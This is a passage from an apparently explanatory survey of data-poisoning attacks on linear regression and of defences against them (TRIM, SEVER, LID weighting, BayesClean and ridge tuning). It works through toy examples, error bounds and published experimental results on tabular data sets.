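4. Repeat the last two steps until the loss stops falling.

The same steps work with a ridge or Lasso penalty added to the loss. Jagielski and colleagues prove that TRIM always stops. It alternates between choosing rows for fixed coefficients and fitting coefficients to fixed rows. Neither step can raise the loss, and there are only finitely many sets of rows. However, it may stop at a set that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

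The example shows both outcomes. Call the honest rows A and B and the added row C, and let the learner keep two of the three. If C has input 1 and response $-10$, TRIM reaches A and B from every starting pair and returns the clean slope of 1. If C has input 100 and response $-100$, the result depends on the start:

| Starting rows | Slope | Residual sizes for A, B and C | Rows kept next | Final slope |
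|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.6, 1.2, 200 | A and B | 1 |
| A and C | −0.9987 | 4.40, 9.19, 0.13 | A and C | −0.9987 |
| B and C | −0.9963 | 4.39, 9.19, 0.37 | A and C | −0.9987 |

The global optimum is still the honest pair, with a loss of 4 compared with 19.3 for A and C. A learner who ran TRIM several times and kept the lowest-loss result would probably find it. In larger data sets, a random start almost always includes poisoned rows, so restarting is less reliable when those rows have high leverage. Screening out rows with extreme inputs before trimming by residual is a sensible precaution.

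### What the error theorem guarantees

The second theorem in Jagielski and colleagues' paper concerns the global optimum. Write $\alpha = p/n$ for the ratio of added to clean rows and assume $\alpha < 1$, so that clean rows are in the majority. Without a penalty, the theorem states that there is a set of at least $(1-\alpha)n$ clean rows on which the trimmed fit has a mean squared error of at most

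$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha} \times \text{(mean squared error of the clean fit on all the clean rows)} .$$

The proof starts from the fact that the $n$ clean rows are one of the sets the learner could have chosen, so the optimal set has a total squared error no larger than theirs. At most $\alpha n$ of the chosen rows are poisoned, so at least $(1-\alpha)n$ are clean. Dropping the poisoned rows cannot increase the total, and dividing by the number of rows left gives the factor $1/(1-\alpha)$. The argument holds however the attacker picks the poisoned rows and however the clean data are distributed.

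The factor is $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the contamination fraction. Jagielski and colleagues quote a factor of 1.25 for $\alpha = 20\%$, which corresponds to $\varepsilon = 17\%$. If the poisoned rows make up 20% of the total, the factor is 1.33. A ridge penalty adds the clean model's penalty term to the right-hand side, which can make the bound much looser.

In the example, $\alpha$ is $1/2$, so the theorem guarantees that the trimmed line fits at least one honest row with a squared error of at most 4. That confines the slope to the range from $-0.2$ to 1.8. Adding a row with input 100 and response $-19$ moves the slope to $-0.19$, close to the lower end, because A and C then fit better together than A and B. The clean squared error rises from 4 to 39. The damage is finite, unlike with ridge, but still large when one row in three is poisoned.

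The theorem does not cover the other $\alpha n$ clean rows, which can be the important ones. Jagielski and colleagues argue that if $\alpha$ is small, the error on the guaranteed subset should be close to the error on all the clean data. That would hold for a random subset, but the attacker influences which rows the learner keeps. Suppose the input is 1 for houses in a small neighbourhood and 0 for all others. Eight of ten clean rows have input 0 and response 0, and the other two have input 1 and responses 0.9 and 1.1. The attacker adds two rows with input 1 and response $-100$. The best ten rows are then the eight zeros and the two poisoned rows, which a slope of $-100$ fits perfectly. The theorem holds because eight clean rows have no error, but every prediction for the small neighbourhood is wrong by about 101.

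Here, corrupting a sixth of the data was enough to break the estimator. The usual limit of almost half applies when every clean row carries information about every coefficient. Rare categories violate that condition, and one-hot encoding produces many of them.

### The learner has to know how many rows to drop

TRIM needs $n$, the number of clean rows, as an input. Weerasinghe and colleagues object that this assumes the learner knows more than it does. If the learner keeps more than $n$ rows, at least one poisoned row stays in, and the attacker's influence is again unlimited. Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning*, point out that a lower bound on $n$ is enough, since the learner can count the surplus clean rows as poisoned.

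But the learner can also discard too many rows. If it keeps only one of the three rows in the example, it can fit any of them exactly, including the poisoned one. In general, the learner must keep enough rows that the clean ones among them determine the coefficients even if all the attacker's rows are kept too.

### Three other ways to discount bad rows

**Low-rank data.** Liu and colleagues study data with many features that really vary in only $k$ directions. Earlier methods with guarantees assumed independent features with very little variance, which Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid. They first recover the $k$ directions by trimming rows that do not fit them, then run trimmed least squares within those directions. They describe the setting as a zero-sum Stackelberg game in which the learner first picks a defence, which is a fitting rule rather than a set of coefficients, and the attacker,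 who knows the rule, then chooses the poisoned rows.

Their first two theorems together give an exact condition for recovering the directions when the clean features have no noise. Let $m$ be the largest number of clean rows that fit into only $k-1$ directions. Recovery is possible if $p + m < n$. Otherwise, some attack keeps every algorithm from succeeding more than half the time, because the attacker can combine those $m$ rows with $p$ new ones into an equally plausible data set. The neighbourhood example fails this condition, with $k = 1$, $m = 8$, $p = 2$ and $n = 10$.

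For the coefficients, they bound the expected squared difference between the learned and true predictions by

$$4\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}\right)^2$$

times a logarithmic factor that depends on the required confidence, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the responses. The bound is loose. Even with no poisoned rows it is $16\sigma^2$ times that factor, and it does not shrink as clean data accumulate. It also needs a condition that the statement lacks. If the eight zero inputs in the neighbourhood example become 0.001, with responses to match, the counting condition holds, but two poisoned rows with response $-40$ can still displace the two informative ones.

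The exact versions of both steps search over subsets and take exponential time. The practical version alternates as TRIM does, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss the global optimum.

**Gradient-based filtering.** SEVER (Diakonikolas et al., 2019) scores rows by their gradients instead of their residuals. For linear regression, the gradient of row $i$'s loss is proportional to $r_i x_i$. The learner fits a model, finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, removes the rows whose gradients lie furthest out in that direction, and refits.

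This catches the row that residuals missed. In the example with input 100 and response $-100$, the poisoned row has the smallest residual but the largest gradient in magnitude. At the least-squares fit, its product $r_i x_i$ is $-49.9$, compared with 13.2 and 36.7 for the honest rows.

The guarantee requires clean gradients to have variance at most $s^2$ in every direction. If a share $\varepsilon$ of poisoned rows shifts the average gradient by $g$, their gradients must average about $g/\varepsilon$, which adds about $g^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance. Once filtering reduces the variance to order $s^2$, the remaining shift is at most of order $s\sqrt\varepsilon$. The filter doesn't search over subsets, so the method runs in polynomial time. The assumption excludes clean data with a few enormous inputs, which the filter may remove.

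**Local intrinsic dimensionality.** This measure, LID for short, describes how a row's distances to its nearest neighbours are spread out. With $r_1, \dots, r_k$ here denoting the distances from a row to its $k$ nearest neighbours and $r_{\max}$ the largest of them, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{LID}} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^k \log\frac{r_j}{r_{\max}}\right)^{-1} .$$

A row's local intrinsic dimensionality, estimated from the distances to its nearest neighbours, is high when the row lies apart from the data and those neighbours are all about equally far away. Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7, while 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give 8.5. Weerasinghe and colleagues (2020) divide the neighbours' average estimate by the row's own, and use the ratio to set weights in a weighted least-squares fit.

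*Closing the BIG-LID* (Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to nonlinear regression and models the interaction as a zero-sum game in which the attacker leads and the learner follows. The learner selects the rows that most affect its validation error, uses their LID values to split them into two groups, lowers the weight of the suspicious group and refits. It repeats this for many rounds and keeps the model with the lowest validation error.

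The paper uses the game mainly to describe the setting. It generates the attack by gradient ascent against an undefended ridge learner, and gives no equilibrium for the defended game and no bound on the error. Giving a row a low weight does not bound the error either. If the learner gives the added row in the opening example a weight of 0.1, the attacker can cancel the effect by multiplying $M$ by about ten. Weerasinghe and colleagues also test an attacker who tries to keep LID values low, and argue that this fails because the nearest neighbours change as the poisoned rows move. This makes gradient ascent difficult, but a different search method might avoid the problem.

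### How small can the error be?

In the strong contamination model, the attacker inspects the clean sample and then replaces any rows it chooses, up to a share $\varepsilon$, with arbitrary values. The attacker in Huber's older model is weaker, because the bad rows are drawn at random from an arbitrary distribution. Even this weaker attacker causes an error that more data cannot remove.

Suppose there is one feature, with standard normal inputs and normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Two slopes that differ by a small $\delta$ then produce distributions of $(x, y)$ that disagree on a share of about $\delta/(\pi\sigma)$ of the data. The attacker can hide the difference entirely if that share is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, slopes $0.35\sigma$ apart look identical, so any estimator must be wrong by at least $0.17\sigma$ for one of them. The unavoidable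 error is therefore of order $\sigma\varepsilon$.

Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2019) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for normally distributed inputs. If the features are uncorrelated with known variances, its error is of order $\sigma\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, even in the strong model. If the correlations are unknown, the number of inputs it needs grows with the square of the number of features, whereas an estimator with unlimited computing time needs only a number proportional to the number of features. As evidence that this gap is real, they showed that algorithms in a broad class have an error of at least order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ if they use much less data. With 1% of the rows poisoned, $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is ten times as large as $\varepsilon$.

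These rates require the clean rows to be independent draws from a well-behaved distribution. TRIM's theorem doesn't require this, but its guarantee is weaker and applies to an optimum that TRIM may not find.

The rows of a time series are not independent, and one corrupted reading affects two of them, as the response in one and an input in the next. In *RobustLDS*, Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026) study this case for a system with $q$ measured quantities over $T$ time steps. They first discard pairs of consecutive readings with extreme values, to deal with leverage, and then estimate the system and the corruptions jointly, with a penalty that sets the estimated corruption to zero at most time steps. If the system's matrix has $k$ nonzero entries, the error is of order $\sqrt{k/T} + \sqrt{q\varepsilon}$, up to logarithmic factors. The second term does not shrink as the series gets longer. The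 attacker in this theorem can choose any values but must choose the times without seeing the data, so the result does not cover strong contamination.

### The trimming threshold as a move in the game

A learner who trims lightly keeps poisoned rows, and one who trims heavily throws away honest ones. Fu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks*, treat the threshold itself as the learner's move. The attacker chooses how extreme to make the poisoned values. Its payoff is the damage they do, while the collector of the data loses that damage plus the value of the honest data it trims. Numbers that respect their ordering of the payoffs are:

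| | Mild poisoning | Severe poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Light trimming | collector −3, attacker 2 | collector −11, attacker 10 |
| Heavy trimming | collector −8, attacker 0 | collector −8, attacker 0 |

If the collector and attacker each move once, at the same time, the collector trims heavily and the attacker poisons severely, although both would prefer light trimming and mild poisoning. Fu and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma. A collector who leads also has to trim heavily, since light trimming would invite severe poisoning. But an attacker who leads can commit to mild poisoning. The collector's best response is then to trim lightly, and both sides gain. The order of play matters here because the loss from discarding honest data makes the game non-zero-sum.

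Fu and colleagues reach the milder outcome by repeating the game. In one strategy, the collector trims lightly until the data quality falls below a limit and then trims heavily for good. Suppose a severe attack escapes notice with probability $p_u$ in each round, and the attacker values the next round at a fraction $d$ of the current one. Then it pays the attacker to stay mild if this costs less than a share

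$$\frac{d(1-p_u)}{1-d\,p_u}$$

of what it could gain per round. With $d = 0.9$, the share is 82% if half of severe attacks escape notice and 47% if nine in ten do. Because noisy data will sooner or later trigger the punishment by accident, a second strategy adjusts the threshold a little after each round instead.

Their analysis of this second strategy takes the principle of least action from physics as an axiom and does not derive it from the players' objectives. They test clustering and classification, with the collector trimming values beyond a chosen percentile. A single percentile describes the attacker's options less well in regression, because a poisoned row with high leverage can do severe damage even with a small residual.

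### How many honest rows can the learner afford to lose?

The cost of trimming depends on how much a fit changes when honest rows disappear. For least squares, deleting row $i$ changes the coefficients by

$$-\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,r_i}{1-h_i} ,$$

so a row matters if it has a large residual, high leverage or both. In the two-row example, deleting the first row raises the slope to 1.3 and deleting the second lowers it to 0.47.

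Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, study least squares when an adversary may delete any $k$ of $n$ rows. They prove that if the rows are drawn independently from a common distribution, least squares is stable with high probability as long as $k$ is much smaller than $n$, even if the true relationship is not linear. With $d$ features, it also keeps its full-sample error rate as long as $k$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{nd}/\log n$. For 10,000 rows and 100 features, that expression is about 109, or 1% of the data. If $k$ is a fixed share of $n$, least squares is provably not stable.

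Trimming is unstable when the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the rows. A learner who drops 20% of the rows may discard many honest ones, and an attacker who knows the trimming rule can influence which ones. Collecting more data does not help if the learner still drops the same share.

Earlier studies found several economic data sets in which deleting a few rows overturned the conclusions. Azar and colleagues attribute this to occasional extreme values in the responses or to correlated rows. On such data, regression with Huber's loss was much less sensitive to deletions. This is consistent with the loss being vulnerable mainly to rows with extreme inputs, since deletion can remove honest rows but cannot add extreme ones.

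## How do ridge and robust estimators compare when they are attacked?

When an attacker can move the inputs only by a limited distance, a ridge penalty can prevent most of the damage. In the two-row example, suppose the attacker can change the inputs $(3, 4)$ by a vector of length at most 3. Before the attack, the learner fixes $\lambda = 10.71$, the penalty that gives the same slope as robust least squares with this budget on the clean data. The attacker wants a large squared error on the clean data, which is $4 + 25(w-1)^2$ for a slope of $w$. The 4 is the same for every slope, so we compare only the excess, $25(w-1)^2$.

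A fixed penalty keeps the ridge slope at or below $\|y\|/(2\sqrt\lambda)$, which is 0.823 here. The slope reaches this limit at inputs of about $(0.85, 3.16)$. This point is 2.31 away from $(3, 4)$, which is within the attacker's budget, so a larger budget would not raise the maximum slope. The lowest slope within the budget is 0.413, at inputs of about $(4.48, 1.39)$.

| What the learner does | Slopes the attacker can produce | Excess error without an attack | Largest excess error |
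|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.553 to 2.572 | 0 | 61.8 |
| Ridge, λ = 10.71 | 0.413 to 0.823 | 2.25 | 8.6 |
| Ridge, λ = 3.12 | 0.512 to 1.489 | 0.31 | 6.0 |
| Robust least squares, ρ = 3, refitted after the attack | 0 to 1.80 | 2.25 | 25 |

The perturbation that does the most harm to least squares moves the ridge slope from 0.7 to 0.717, a slight improvement. The drawback of ridge is that it underestimates the slope when nobody attacks. It also does worse than least squares against an attacker who lowers the slope, with an excess of 8.6 compared with 5.0.

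A penalty of 10.71 is too large for this attacker, because it protects against a large residual and the attacker wants a large clean error. The fixed penalty with the smallest worst-case error is 3.12, where the attacker does equal harm by raising or lowering the slope. Even a small chance of an attack justifies this penalty. If the learner faces either no attack or the worst one for its method, ridge with $\lambda = 3.12$ has a lower expected error than least squares once the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.6%. With $\lambda = 10.71$, the threshold is about 4%.

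Robust least squares and ridge with $\lambda = 10.71$ give the same fit on clean data, but the attacker can do almost three times as much damage to robust least squares. This is because robust least squares recalculates its penalty from the poisoned data, while ridge keeps the penalty fixed in advance. Moving the inputs 1.64 away from the direction of $y$ raises the recalculated penalty enough to make the slope zero.

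### The 2018 experiments on regression data

In the published experiments, the attacker controls a share of the training rows and can give them any values within the range of the clean data. Jagielski and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison of this kind in 2018. They used three data sets, which recorded doses of the blood thinner Warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. With a separate column for each category, these had 167, 89 and 275 features. They took 1,400 records from each and used a third for training, so the house-price model had fewer than two training rows per coefficient. Poisoned rows made up 4% to 20% of the training data, and the results are averages over five runs.

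The study covered least squares, ridge, the Lasso and elastic net, which combines the ridge and Lasso penalties. But it gives detailed results only for ridge and the Lasso, so it doesn't show how much the ridge penalty helped compared with no penalty.

Regularization did not prevent large errors under attack. On the house-price data, the attack multiplied the ridge model's test error by 60. On the Warfarin data, with 20% of the rows poisoned, the median change in a patient's predicted dose was 151% for ridge and 139% for the Lasso. For the worst-affected tenth of patients, the change was at least 460% for ridge and 359% for the Lasso. The attack affected the loan model much less. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that this is because a linear model fits the loan data badly even without poisoning, so the clean rows are already widely scattered and poisoned rows have less effect.

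The measured damage also depends heavily on the quality of the attack. For the Lasso on house prices with 20% poisoning, an attack adapted from earlier work on classifiers led to a mean squared error of 0.054, while the best new attack led to 0.369. A researcher who tried only the older attack would have underestimated the model's error under attack by a factor of almost seven.

The researchers then tested defences against the strongest attack they had found for each model. These included TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the rows with the smallest residuals, as well as Huber's loss and RANSAC. They also tried RONI, a method from spam filtering that rejects a row if including it makes predictions noticeably worse on a small sample. The headline figures compare different things:

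| Reported figure | Error being assessed | Error it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 60 times higher | Ridge under attack, no defence | Ridge on clean data |
| 3.28 times higher | Huber under attack | Ridge under attack, no defence |
| 4.66 times higher | RANSAC under attack | The model fitted to clean data |
| Within 1% | TRIM under attack | The model fitted to clean data |
| 1,295, 75 and 71 times lower | TRIM under attack | Huber, RANSAC and RONI under attack |

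The most informative of these results is that TRIM stayed within 1% of the error without poisoning. The large ratios in the bottom row are less informative. RONI raised the error of the undefended ridge model by 18%, and 60.22 times 1.18 is 71, so the comparison with RONI seems to come from ridge on house prices. In that case, TRIM would already look 60 times better than no defence, and most of the ratio reflects the strength of the attack. The ratios for Huber and RANSAC must come from other tests, because the figures for ridge on house prices imply ratios of only about 198 and 5.

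In one test, TRIM's error was 6% lower than the error of the Lasso fitted to clean data. TRIM keeps as many rows as there were clean ones, so removing exactly the poisoned rows would have reproduced the clean fit. It probably kept a few harmless poisoned rows in place of clean rows that fitted badly.

TRIM had two advantages in these tests. It was given the number of clean rows, and the attacker had optimised the poison against an undefended model. The attacks were not the worst possible even against that model. On the Warfarin data, the ridge model's error was 30% higher when the attacker prepared the poison on substitute data than when the attacker knew the real training set. Less information cannot help an attacker who finds the best attack, so the optimisation with full information must have missed it.

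### Less conspicuous attacks

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues came to a much less favourable conclusion in January 2026. They found that defences which look for badly fitting rows often miss poisoned rows that resemble clean ones. They used data on loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances, with between 253 and 9,868 training rows. They poisoned up to 45% of the rows and averaged the results over ten random splits. The attacks ranged from ones designed without regard to detection to ones designed mainly to avoid it.

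They measure a defence by its gain, the percentage by which it lowers the test error of the attacked model:

$$\text{gain} = 100 \times \frac{\text{error without the defence} - \text{error with it}}{\text{error without the defence}} .$$

A negative gain means the learner would have done better without the defence. Even against attacks that weren't designed to avoid detection, some defences reduced the error only when less than about 15% of the rows were poisoned, and increased it above that level. Against the most cautious attacks, most defences had a negative gain. Huber's loss did badly on every data set except appliances. The paper reports the individual gains only in charts.

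Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used no ridge penalty for the unprotected model in this comparison. They first chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation on clean data, but the value was so small that ridge and least squares performed almost identically, so they set it to zero. Their results therefore show that a defence can be worse than least squares, but provide little evidence about ridge with a penalty large enough to affect performance.

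Even that baseline differs slightly from ordinary least squares, because the researchers started from zero coefficients and took only 30 to 70 gradient steps. On the loan data, with 30 steps of size 0.1, a coefficient along a direction with variance 0.1 moves only about 26% of the way to its least-squares value. Stopping early therefore shrinks the coefficients much as a ridge penalty does, and may have partly protected the undefended model.

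Part of the gap between this study and the 2018 one must also come from the defences' settings. TRIM, SEVER and a related method called Proda rejected 40% of the rows regardless of how many were poisoned. (Proda fits models to many small random groups of rows, refits each model to the rows it predicts best, and keeps the one with the lowest error.) With 10% poisoning, even a perfect filter that had to reject 40% of the rows would discard a third of the clean ones. With 45% poisoning, at least 8% of the rows it kept would be poisoned.

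TRIM repeatedly fits the line, drops the rows with the largest residuals, and refits. In a simulated example with one feature, it was given the exact number of poisoned rows and still failed once they exceeded about 24% of the data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think that so many poisoned rows pull the fitted line close enough to themselves that clean rows have residuals as large as theirs or larger. TRIM then drops clean rows in place of poisoned ones, and refitting moves the line further in the attacker's direction.

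### BayesClean

The same study proposes a defence called BayesClean, which doesn't need to know how many rows are poisoned. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which assigns probabilities to the possible coefficients, and rejects rows that lie too far from their predicted values. The model assumes normal noise with variance $s^2$ and coefficients that are normally distributed around zero with variance $v$. The average coefficients, given the data, are then a ridge fit with $\lambda = s^2/v$. BayesClean estimates $s^2$ and $v$ from the poisoned data, which means that the attacker influences the penalty. The uncertainty of the prediction for row $i$ has variance

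$$\sigma_i^2 = s^2\left(1 + x_i^\top (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}x_i\right) .$$

BayesClean accepts a row if its response is within $0.5\,\sigma_i$ of the prediction and rejects it if the distance is more than $1.5\,\sigma_i$. Rows in between are meant for inspection, but the experiments rejected them too. (The printed rule compares $|y_i|$ with $|w^\top x_i + 0.5\,\sigma_i|$. This would reject a row that lies exactly on a large negative prediction, so anyone implementing the method should use the distance $|y_i - w^\top x_i|$ instead.)

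BayesClean helped more consistently than the other defences. It was competitive when few rows were poisoned and the attack was conspicuous. When more than about 20% to 30% of rows were poisoned, it beat most of the others, even against cautious attacks. DUTI, which uses a small trusted sample to find suspicious rows, also did well except on the Boston data, where it had only eight trusted rows for 13 features.

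Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute BayesClean's advantage to the predictive variance, which grows when poisoned rows conflict with clean ones. BayesClean may also do better because it discards more data. With normal noise and no attack, only 38% of rows lie within half a standard deviation of the prediction, so BayesClean would reject about 62%. The other filters could reject only 40%, so some poison was certain to remain at the highest poisoning rate. A fairer test would let every method discard the same share of rows.

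BayesClean also remains vulnerable to rows with extreme inputs. The second term in $\sigma_i^2$ is the ridge version of leverage and is always below 1, so it can widen the accepted band by at most a factor of $\sqrt2$. In the earlier example with an added row of input 100 and response $-100$, the fitted line passes close to the poisoned row, and the two honest rows have residuals of about 4.4 and 9.2. The estimated noise has a standard deviation of about 7, so the band extends about 3.6 on each side of the line. BayesClean would keep the poisoned row and reject both honest ones. Three rows are too few for a serious test, but the example shows that a band around the fitted line can't protect the learner once a single row has pulled the line close to itself.

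### Choosing λ on poisoned data

A learner who relies on ridge has to choose $\lambda$ without knowing whether there has been an attack. In the two-row example, suppose the attacker raises the least-squares slope as far as the budget allows. The penalty that brings the slope back to exactly 1 is then $z^\top y - \|z\|^2$, where $z$ holds the altered inputs:

| Budget ρ | Least-squares slope after the attack | Best λ |
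|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 5.17 | 4.3 |

When the attacker increases the slope, the best ridge penalty rises with the strength of the attack, levels off and then falls. By $\rho = 4$, the inputs are so small that a moderate penalty is enough to control the slope. When the attacker lowers the slope, the best penalty is zero for every budget, because ridge can only shrink the slope further.

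A learner with enough trusted data to find the best $\lambda$ after the attack would limit the excess error to 5.0 for $\rho = 3$, compared with 6.0 for the best $\lambda$ chosen in advance. The improvement is modest because the attacker switches to lowering the slope.

Ordinary cross-validation cannot replace trusted data, because the rows used to check the model may be poisoned too. In the example with $\rho = 3$, the most damaging attack on least squares changes the inputs to about $(0.98, 1.78)$. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits each of these two rows in turn and predicts the other, then selects $\lambda = 0$, although the best penalty is 6.5. It picks the penalty that gives the best predictions on the altered data, and shrinking the slope makes those predictions worse.

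*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers, studies the choice of $\lambda$ in image classification. One of its experiments uses logistic regression to separate pairs of classes, such as the handwritten digits 0 and 8. The attacker replaced up to 35% of the 5,000 images in each training set. The learner chose $\lambda$ using a separate trusted set of 500 or 1,000 images, which the attacker also knew.

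The experiments compared this learner, which chooses its penalty on trusted data, with three others. The attack greatly increased the test error of the model with no penalty, and the result was similar when the penalty was chosen by cross-validation on clean data, which is how analysts often set $\lambda$. A very large fixed penalty limited the increase in error but made the model less accurate when there was no attack. The learner that used trusted data performed about as well as the unpenalised model on clean data and about as well as the model with the large penalty under heavy poisoning.

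The chosen $\lambda$ rose as the attacker replaced more images and then levelled off, much as in the first four rows of the table above, though the attackers work differently. The Lasso penalty reduced the damage about as much as the ridge penalty, which suggests that choosing the penalty's strength on trusted data mattered more than its form.

On two of the three data sets, the learner who adjusted $\lambda$ had a lower test error with a smaller trusted set, and on the third it had a higher error. A larger trusted set gives the learner a better estimate of the right penalty, but an attacker who knows the set can also use it to prepare poison that works better on new data. The attacker loses this benefit if the learner keeps the set secret.

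These results may not carry over fully to linear regression. A classifier's error rate can't exceed 100%, but squared error has no upper limit, so a single badly chosen penalty can increase it far more. A trusted sample seems at least as worthwhile in regression, though the size of the benefit could be quite different.

### How ridge did against attacks that include categories

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues provide more recent measurements for ridge regression itself. Their house-price and health-care data come from the same collection as the 2018 study, with responses scaled to between 0 and 1. With all features included, the mean squared errors on unseen data, averaged over ten runs, were:

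| Poisoned rows, as a share of the original training rows | House prices | Health care |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.0125 | 0.0042 |
| 8% | 0.0163 | 0.0075 |
| 12% | 0.0201 | 0.0124 |
| 16% | 0.0251 | 0.0186 |
| 20% | 0.0304 | 0.0257 |

At 20% poisoning, the highest rate, the root mean squared error is about 17% of the full range of house prices and 16% of the range in the health-care data. Raising the poisoning rate from 4% to 20% multiplied the mean squared error by 2.4 for house prices and by 6.1 for health care. The paper doesn't report the models' error without poisoning, so we can't calculate how much the first 4% increased it.

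Their penalty was chosen on unpoisoned data and stayed fixed under attack. The same arrangement gave poor protection in the classification experiments, so the table probably understates how well ridge could do with a trusted sample. When Guedes-Ayala and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 10 on house prices, the gap between a better and a worse method of optimising the numerical features shrank, as with the gain from changing categories.

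### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the attacker can change. If the attacker can move every row a little, trimming has no untouched rows to keep, and a suitable ridge penalty is a sensible defence. If the attacker can add a few extreme rows, trimming can remove them, while a fixed ridge penalty fails. The 2018 and 2026 studies fall between these cases because the poisoned rows had to stay within set limits but could make up a large share of the data. The 2018 study tested poisoning only up to 20%, just below the level at which TRIM began to fail in the later simulation.

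In both studies, the attacker prepared the poison against a model with no defence. A defence's failure under these conditions is strong evidence against it, because an attacker who knew the defence could do at least as much damage. Success is weaker evidence, because neither TRIM's result in 2018 nor BayesClean's in 2026 shows how the defence would perform against an attack designed to defeat it.

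Tuning can reverse the ranking of ridge and robust estimators. TRIM was set to keep the correct number of rows in one study and to reject a fixed 40% in the other. In most of the regression experiments, the ridge penalty was chosen using clean data, which tends to make it small, and the 2026 study used no penalty. No study here compares a ridge model tuned on trusted data with a well-tuned trimming method on the same poisoned regression data.

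The choice of error measure can also make the same result look different. If the 2018 figures for ridge on house prices all come from the same test, the undefended model had 60 times the error of the clean model, RANSAC had 4.66 times, and TRIM had about 1.01 times. Relative to the undefended model, RANSAC reduced the error by 92% and TRIM by 98%. Both reductions look excellent, although RANSAC's squared error was more than four times TRIM's.
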